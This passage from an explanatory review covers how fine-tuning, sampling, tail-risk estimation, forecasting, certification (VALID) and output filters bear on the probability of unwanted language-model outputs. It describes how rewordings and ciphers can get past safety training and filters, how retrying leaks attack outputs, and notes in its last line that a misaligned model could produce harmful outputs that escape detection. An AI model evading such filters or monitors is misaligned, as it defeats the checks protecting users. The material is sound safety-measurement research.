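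Researchers can also estimate the optimum before any fine-tuning, because it depends only on the base model and the reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per prompt from a base model and calculated the highest reward possible at each distance from it. They did this for Pythia-1B summarising Reddit posts and for Zephyr-7B replying safely to prompts designed to draw out harmful text. Models trained with GRPO and an older algorithm, PPO, earned rewards well below this limit at every distance tested, even after a broad search for good settings.

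Best-of-N sampling, a much simpler method, came close to the limit throughout. It draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. If unwanted outputs always score lowest, it returns one only when all N samples are unwanted. With a base probability of 0.001 for an unwanted output, drawing three samples lowers the probability of returning one to one in a billion. That is lower than in the ideal fine-tuned model at β = 1, but each answer takes three times as much compute to generate.

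The comparison covers two fairly small models and measures average reward, which rare outputs barely affect. In the worked case, an output with probability 4.5 × 10^−8 lowers the average reward by less than a millionth. If training stopped with that probability a hundred times higher, the average would still be within 0.00005 of the optimum. A model can therefore score almost perfectly while the probability of a particular unwanted output is far from its ideal value.

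The reward may also be wrong. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that errors in a reward model do more damage as β gets smaller. The table applies the formula to the same output, first with the intended score and then with a mistaken score 3 above the rest.

| β | Probability if scored 10 below | Probability if scored 3 above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 × 10^−4 | 0.0013 |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10^−8 | 0.020 |
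| 0.1 | 3.7 × 10^−47 | nearly 1 |

Lowering β makes bad outputs extremely rare if the reward model scores them correctly, but a single bad output that it scores too highly can then receive most of the probability. Averaging several reward models reduces errors that differ from model to model, but not errors they all share.

### Exact and observed support

Fine-tuning leaves the exact support unchanged, but it can greatly change which outputs people see. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (*The Invisible Leash?*, 2025) measured this for correct answers, which are outputs that developers want. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

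Their measure, empirical support, is the set of questions for which at least one of n sampled answers passes the check. If a model answers a question correctly with probability s, the question enters this observed support with probability

1 − (1 − s)^n.

If a model answers a question correctly once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is a 56% chance that 8,192 samples will include at least one correct answer. If it answers correctly once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.8%. In both cases, the model gives the correct answers a nonzero probability.

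Wu and colleagues compared trained models with their starting models, using the same number of samples and the same settings. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did.

| Trained model | Samples per question | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 8,192 maths, 2,048 other | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
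| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | same | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | same | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | same | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 4,096 maths, 1,024 other | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | same | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 256, maths only | 761 | 83 | 104 |
| Open Vision Reasoner 7B | 8,192, visual maths only | 781 | 3 | 4 |

Training made single answers more reliable, but for every model, the questions it no longer solved outnumbered those it newly solved. On five maths benchmarks, the average accuracy of a ProRL model rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, one attempt succeeded 12% of the time before training and 96% after, but with 2,048 attempts both versions solved every puzzle. On a task about counting animals' legs, training raised the success rate with one attempt from 4% to 28%, but lowered it with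 1,024 attempts from 40% to 30%.

The smallest differences, such as 23 against 16, could be due to chance. But if training had changed nothing, random sampling would produce about as many gains as losses, so chance does not explain the first ProRL model's 163 losses and 36 gains.

The sampler may account for some of the lost answers. Wu and colleagues used top-p at 0.95, which discards more alternatives when training makes a model more confident, so some answers may be impossible to sample even though the model still gives them some probability. Some of the starting models' successes may also be lucky guesses, since many of the checks cover only the final answer and thousands of attempts give a model many chances to guess it.

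### Why correct answers disappear

The optimum wouldn't lose any correct answers. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, it multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is at least 1. If β is 0.1 and the base model solves a question once in 10,000 attempts, the optimum would solve it 69% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected share of questions solved can't fall at any number of samples. The losses must therefore have another cause, such as real training departing from this optimum or the sampler's truncation.

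Plyusov and colleagues trace one such departure to the small groups that GRPO uses. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are correct, but one good method of solving it appears in only 1% of answers. A group leaves this method out and still changes the weights if it contains both correct and incorrect answers but none that use the method. For a group of N answers, the probability of this is

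(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N,

where μ is the share of correct answers, here 0.5, and τ is the share using the rare method, here 0.01. The first term counts all groups without the rare method. The other two remove groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, because those produce no signal.

This probability is 49% with groups of 2, rises to 92% with groups of 8, then falls to 72% with groups of 32 and 8% with groups of 256. Each such update raises the probability of the common correct answers in its sample. Because probabilities must sum to one, the rare method can lose probability even while correct answers as a whole gain it.

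Plyusov and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by giving less weight to groups in which most answers were correct. With Qwen2.5-7B and groups of 8, the average share of maths problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.1% to 70.3%. This result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the change also shifts training towards harder questions.

Other kinds of fine-tuning don't necessarily shrink the observed support. Wu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one by imitating worked solutions and the other with a variant of GRPO. With 256 samples per question, the imitation-trained model started solving at least as many questions as it stopped solving on all six benchmarks. The GRPO-trained model stopped solving more questions than it started solving on four of them.

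In these experiments, correct solutions that training rewarded disappeared from thousands of samples, even though their probability stayed positive. The same can happen to an unwanted output, so its absence from a test doesn't show that training has removed it.

### Whether some prompt brings the behaviour back

These probabilities depend on the prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, some prompts can still elicit a behaviour that training has made rare but not removed.

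The proof treats the model's distribution over texts as a weighted sum of a well-behaved distribution and a badly behaved one. This step assumes little, because any distribution can be split into two parts. The theorem also requires that the badly behaved part behave badly on average after every possible prompt, and that its predictions stay at least a fixed distance from those of the other part, however long the text becomes.

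A positive probability doesn't guarantee either condition. The yes/no model with repeating scores gives "no" a probability of 0.348 after every prefix, so no prompt can change that probability. In principle, a model could give an unwanted output a probability of one in a trillion after every prompt. Softmax therefore doesn't imply the theorem's conclusion.

Real models respond strongly to their prompts, so the assumptions may be roughly right for some behaviours. The evidence is indirect, because nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a model. Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in, a copy of Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model that they had fine-tuned to show the opposite behaviour on traits such as agreeableness. The copy's predictions remained very different from the original's over the lengths they tested. This shows that two models trained to behave differently continue to do so, but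 not that the chat model contains anything like the copy.

The theorem is also limited because it assumes that every sentence has a true score for good or bad behaviour, and it concerns only the next sentence after the prompt. This suits a rude or biased remark but not a long set of instructions that must be accurate throughout, though Wolf and colleagues suggest that larger units of text could replace sentences. They also acknowledge that limiting prompt length might offer some protection, and their model doesn't include a separate filter that checks outputs.

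The formula for the optimum supports a more modest conclusion without splitting the model in two. The same training can leave an unwanted output far more likely after one prompt than after another. In the worked case, training multiplies the odds of the unwanted output by e^−10 for every prompt. A base-model probability of 0.001 becomes 4.5 × 10^−8, 0.5 becomes 4.5 × 10^−5, and 0.999 becomes 0.043. The last result is nearly a million times the first.

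This calculation assumes that the reward gap is the same after every prompt and that training reaches the optimum on all of them. A larger gap for the worst prompts would lower the figures, and a reward model that scores responses to unusual prompts inaccurately would raise them. The formula and the theorem can't be used to determine how much of a behaviour remains in a particular model, or after which prompts.

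### When a tiny probability is as good as zero

For a fixed prompt, a probability of 4.5 × 10^−8 can be zero for practical purposes. In 1,000 samples, the chance of seeing the output at least once is about 0.0045%. A program that sends the same prompt 1,000 times a day would produce the output about once every 60 years on average, which is less often than many trusted safeguards fail.

The probability of an unwanted output must include every version of it, not just one particular string. If a recipe has 10^30 possible wordings and each has a probability of 10^−36, the chance of getting some version of it is one in a million. The probability must also be for the deployed model with its actual sampling settings, since a higher temperature could make the output more likely.

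Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the harm and the number of samples, and must be reassessed for many queries and varying prompts. If a user adds even one sentence to the prompt, the model computes a new distribution, and the old figure of 4.5 × 10^−8 no longer applies.

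## Measuring and bounding the probability of unwanted outputs

### One string, a category and all prompts

Someone who says that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving out a recipe for a poison could mean any of three probabilities:

- the probability of one exact string after one prompt
- the total probability, after one prompt, of every string in a category, such as all usable versions of the recipe
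- the probability of that category across prompts, which can be an average over the prompts people send or the maximum over every prompt they could send.

These can differ greatly. Suppose each of the recipe's 10^30 wordings now has a probability of 10^−37 after a typical prompt, but for one prompt in 10,000, the model outputs some version of the recipe 10% of the time.

| Quantity | Probability |
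|---|---|
| One wording, typical prompt | 10^−37 |
| Any wording, typical prompt | 10^−7 |
| Any wording, average over prompts | about 10^−5 |
| Any wording, worst prompt | 0.1 |

The average probability of producing the recipe, in any wording, is about 100 times the probability for a typical prompt, because nearly all of the average comes from the rare prompts (0.0001 × 0.1 = 10^−5). The average determines how many recipes ordinary use will produce, while the maximum matters when someone is searching for a prompt that works.

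A real model's probability of giving a harmful answer can differ greatly between prompts that mean the same thing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 309 harmful requests from a public test set, had another model reword each one 25 times without trying to trick the model under test, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated probability of 9.3 × 10^−7. One rewording raised it to 0.19, about 200,000 times as high.

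### What a test without failures shows

The expected number of unwanted outputs is their rate multiplied by the number of responses. Angell and colleagues note that people send language models billions of queries a day. At a rate of 10^−7, a billion responses contain 100 unwanted outputs on average. If the responses are independent, the chance that there are none is e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44. A million responses at the same rate would contain 0.1 on average, so a developer who read all of them would find no unwanted outputs about 90% of the time.

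Suppose a test of n independent responses finds no failures. If the true rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a test of n responses finds no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Ten thousand responses without a failure give a bound of 0.0003, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion responses. To lower the bound to 10^−7, a developer would need 30 million responses without a failure, and the bound would apply only to the mix of prompts in the test.

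Angell and colleagues show how much a small test can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without trying to get around the safety training. They first generated one answer per request by always picking the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 answers per request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | With at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
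| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would make about 63% of requests appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. But the same judge found harmful answers from Olmo-3-7B for only 17.9% of requests. Unless the judge makes more false alarms on the other models' answers, false alarms can't explain most of the figures for the three models at the top.

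### Estimating what direct sampling misses

Importance sampling can estimate a small probability without waiting for the event to occur. It draws outputs from a second model that produces the unwanted kind more often, and then corrects for the difference. Each unwanted output counts as

(its probability under the tested model) / (its probability under the second model)

instead of as 1. Suppose unwanted outputs have a total probability of 10^−6 under the tested model and 0.1 under the second, and the ratio is 10^−5 for each of them. A thousand draws from the second model then contain about 100 unwanted outputs. Each counts as 10^−5, so they add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 draws gives 10^−6. Direct sampling would need about a million draws to find a single case.

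The correction works only if the second model can produce every unwanted output that the tested model can. Softmax guarantees this in principle, but if the second model rarely produces the wordings that the tested model is most likely to produce, the estimate will usually be too low.

Angell and colleagues used an altered, less safe version of each tested model as the second model. Their estimates generally matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 10^−4. However, this comparison covers only requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples. The paper's much smaller estimates, including one of 5 × 10^−12, are far too small to check by direct sampling.

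Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoided the need for a judge by studying a property that a formula can compute. They asked how often a model with 8 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, continues a story with text that is very hard to read. Their sampler starts with one 100-token continuation, cuts it at a random point and lets the model rewrite the rest. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, by a rule that favours hard text. Over many steps, this draws each continuation with a probability proportional to

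P(x) × exp(bias × difficulty of x),

which has the same form as the optimum for fine-tuning with a penalty. They ran the sampler with biases of different strengths in both directions, corrected for each bias and combined the results.

Using about 400 million generated tokens, the same number as 4.2 million direct samples used, this method reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. The estimates for the rarest texts are rough. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of them by nearly their full value, so Dorman and colleagues claim only that they are likely to have the right order of magnitude. Some of the hardest texts were long repetitions of the syllable "ru", which no person would write, but the model gave them high probabilities for their length.

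### Rare tokens over random prompts

The methods so far fix the prompt and estimate how often sampling produces an unwanted output. Wu and Hilton had earlier posed the reverse problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They wanted to estimate how likely a model is to output a particular token when the prompt is random and the model always picks its most likely token.

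They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of English words drawn independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2^32) random prompts. They then picked tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, so direct sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

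Two of the methods apply versions of importance sampling to prompts. The first makes tokens more common at each position if they tend to raise the target token's logit. The second changes one token of the prompt at a time and can find combinations of tokens that raise the logit only when they appear together. The second method did better on the larger models, where such combinations probably matter more.

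The other two methods estimate the probability without searching for prompts that produce the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then uses the curve to estimate the chance that the gap closes. The other splits the network's final hidden state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sampled prompts. It pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many of these would give the target the highest logit. The count is biased if the two parts aren't independent.

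Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the measure gives a larger penalty to underestimates, which offer false reassurance. Importance sampling did best, the pairing method came next, and the bell curve method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop methods that don't search for prompts that produce the output. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its prompt, nobody could find a prompt that produced a given output, but it would be easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

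Many estimates were zero, which makes the score infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In practice, a developer wouldn't know those probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) replaced the score with one that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also proposed a sampler that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones.

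If each step has a probability of 1/10, nine steps in a row have a probability of 10^−9. The sampler starts with a population of hidden states and scores each by the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. It drops the states that score below a threshold and replaces them with copies of the rest. It then moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes a state below the threshold and favouring states that resemble those from ordinary prompts. It repeats this with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, above which the target token has the highest logit. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions of states that passed each threshold.

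On the same tests, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while the pairing method tended to overestimate, especially for those tokens. The new sampler was less biased than the pairing method, but its errors varied more from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new sampler did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the pairing method did best because of its upward bias.

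Even the reference values are uncertain. A token with a true probability of 10^−9 is the model's top choice only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of about 48%. The sampler may also reach hidden states that no real prompt produces, and its result depends on how well a fitted distribution describes the real states. Parulekar and Liu therefore warn against treating its estimates as certified bounds. Nobody has tested either set of methods on large models or on natural prompts. Single tokens are also an easy case because, as Wu and Hilton point out, a developer worried about one could filter it out.

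### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer who has tested a thousand prompts may want to know how bad the worst of a hundred thousand will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. Queries that never produce the behaviour in testing can still have very different elicitation probabilities, so measuring these probabilities gives the developer more information than a count of zero does.

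Let Q(n) be the threshold that the elicitation probability reaches for only one query in n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that −log Q(n) should follow a power law when n is large. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which turns the power law into a straight line against log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

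Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as n grows tenfold. Under the power law, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore about 0.002 for the worst query in 10,000 and 0.017 for the worst in 100,000.

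They tested the method on two versions of Claude and their base models, using requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries per substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

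Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries succeeds when each gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If 100,000 queries each have a 10^−5 probability of producing an unwanted output, the chance that at least one of them does so is 63%, although none would look dangerous in a test. One study's forecasts of this chance, made from 1,000 test queries, had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

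Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, since a single pass through the model is enough to compute it. This measure leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst query fell to 0.17 powers of ten, but the test was probably easier. So few samples can detect only fairly large probabilities, which leave less room for error.

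Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts using the probability of any harmful answer. They estimated the risk for 30% of their reworded requests and used those estimates to predict accurately how likely the other 70% were to include a request above a given risk. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests in the second group probably had similar requests in the first.

All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. They also checked their forecasts on at most a few hundred thousand queries, whereas a deployed model may receive billions.

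### A bound that holds for every prompt

A forecast cannot rule out a new prompt that works better than any in the test. For systems with a narrow purpose, *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that holds for every prompt, including those an attacker designs. Its method, VALID, uses a capable general model, L, and a much smaller guide model, G. G is trained from scratch only on text from the intended domain, such as medical questions and answers, and never sees the prompt.

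VALID answers a prompt x as follows:

1. Draw an answer y from L. Let N be its length in tokens.
2. Compute L(y | x), the probability of the answer under L, and G(y), its probability under the guide.
3. Return the answer if log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, where k is a threshold that the developer chooses.
4. Otherwise draw another answer. After T rejected attempts, abstain.

If M(y | x) is the probability that the whole system returns y, then for every prompt x,

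M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The bound follows from the test in step 3. On any attempt, the system draws y with probability L(y | x). If that probability is above 2^(kN) × G(y), the system always rejects y. Otherwise, the attempt returns y with probability at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Over up to T attempts, the probability of returning y is therefore at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). None of these terms depends on the prompt, so no prompt can raise the bound.

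For example, if the guide gives each token of a 20-token off-topic answer a probability of 1/16, then G(y) is 2^−80. With k = 2 and T = 1, the bound is 2^40 × 2^−80 = 2^−40, or about 9 × 10^−13. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes L give each of these tokens a probability of 0.9, L writes the answer 12% of the time. The system still never returns it, because the ratio of L's probability to the guide's is about 2^77, far above the limit of 2^40. An attack that raises L's probability further makes the answer fail the test by a wider margin. For an on-topic answer whose tokens each have a probability of 1/4 or more under the guide, the bound is at least 1, so it has no effect.

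Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. When k was set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, the bound was below 10^−10 for 95% of the off-topic texts in each test. For the medical system, L was Llama 3 8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. The median bound on an off-topic answer was about 24 orders of magnitude lower than the probability L gave that answer after an ordinary prompt.

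A certificate for the system has to cover the worst off-topic answer in the test set, not the median. This is harder, partly because short answers have weaker bounds. In the example, shortening the answer from 20 tokens to 5 would weaken the bound to about 0.001. Emde and colleagues had to wrongly reject 15% of on-topic answers to bring the bound for every off-topic answer in the medical test below 10^−5. They also ran a standard set of medical questions, counting a question as correct only if L chose the right option and VALID accepted the full correct answer.

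| Bound on every off-topic test answer | Medical questions correct |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10^−5 | 66.7% |
| 10^−10 | 47.7% |

The certificate holds for every prompt, but it bounds the probability of only one output string at a time. Bounding the whole off-topic category would require adding up the bounds on all its strings, which Emde and colleagues call intractable, so they instead use the largest bound on any string in a finite test set. Their example is a service that handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one answer from such a set per year, for which they recommend a bound of about 10^−9. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so this bound is low enough if the set contains a single answer. If the set contains 1,000 answers, each with a bound of 10^−9, the guarantee allows up to about 315 such answers a year.

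For strings of a fixed length, the sum simplifies to 2^(kN) × T × (the guide's total probability for the category). In the 20-token example, limiting the whole category to one in 1,000 would require the guide's total probability for it to be below about 10^−15. By the 3/n rule, confirming this by direct sampling would take about 3 × 10^15 outputs from the guide, with none off-topic.

VALID also checks only whether an answer looks like text from the domain. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns, so a tax chatbot might also give it to someone who asks how often to shower. The guide usually can't distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning, so a medical system could still give dangerous medical advice. Emde and colleagues accept that the method probably can't align a model, though it can limit the model's answers on other subjects.

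### Output filters

VALID is a type of output filter, a rule that accepts or rejects a whole sequence after the model has written it. If a program can check a property without error and the system never returns an output that fails the check, such outputs have exactly zero probability after every prompt. For example, a program can check whether an output parses as JSON, contains a certain word or exceeds 500 characters. Retrying until an output passes can take many attempts when valid outputs are rare.

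No program can decide without error whether a text is a usable recipe for a poison, so developers rely on an imperfect classifier, often another language model. Emde and colleagues cite, for example, Llama Guard, which sorts inputs and outputs into categories of unsafe content. A filter that uses a classifier with fixed rules still gives zero probability to every string the classifier rejects, but those aren't exactly the harmful strings. Wu and Hilton suggest making a vague event such as "the model writes buggy code" precise by prompting GPT-4 to label the code as buggy or not. A filter based on that label would exclude all code that GPT-4 labels buggy, but would let through any buggy code that it labels bug-free.

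The remaining risk depends on the filter's errors. Let b be the probability that the model writes a harmful output, m the share of harmful outputs that the filter misses, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly rejects. If the system refuses to answer whenever the filter rejects an output, it returns a harmful output with probability b × m. If b is 0.0001 and m is 1%, that probability is one in a million, or 1,000 harmful outputs per billion. If f is 0.1%, the filter also blocks about a million harmless outputs per billion.

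If the system instead retries until the filter accepts an output, the probability that it returns a harmful one is

b × m / (b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − f)).

This makes a large difference for prompts that cause the model to write harmful text nearly every time, but almost none for ordinary prompts.

| Prompt | Harmful before filtering | Refuse after a rejection | Retry until accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
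| Ordinary | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Successful attack | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |

Each retry gives the model another chance to write something harmful that the filter misses. Limiting the number of attempts to T reduces this effect, so VALID's bound grows only in proportion to T.

Dorman and colleagues point out that some properties, such as the difficulty of a text, are hard to judge before the text is complete. They suggest monitoring something easier to measure during generation, such as the number of repeated tokens, and stopping early if it gets too high. This adds errors, because it misses some difficult texts that don't repeat tokens and stops some harmless texts that do.

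The miss rate m is an average over a particular collection of harmful outputs, and it can be much higher on other collections. A filter that misses 1% of harmful texts in plain English might miss nearly all of them in a cipher, so an attacker could usually evade it by asking for output in that cipher. Adding a second filter that also misses 1% reduces the combined miss rate to 0.01% if the two filters' mistakes are independent, but if both miss the same texts, the combined rate stays at 1%.

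Testing a filtered system may not reveal these misses. If developers look for failures with the same classifier that filters the outputs, they will find none, because every output they test has already passed it. A different judge can find some of the misses, but Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that escape detection.
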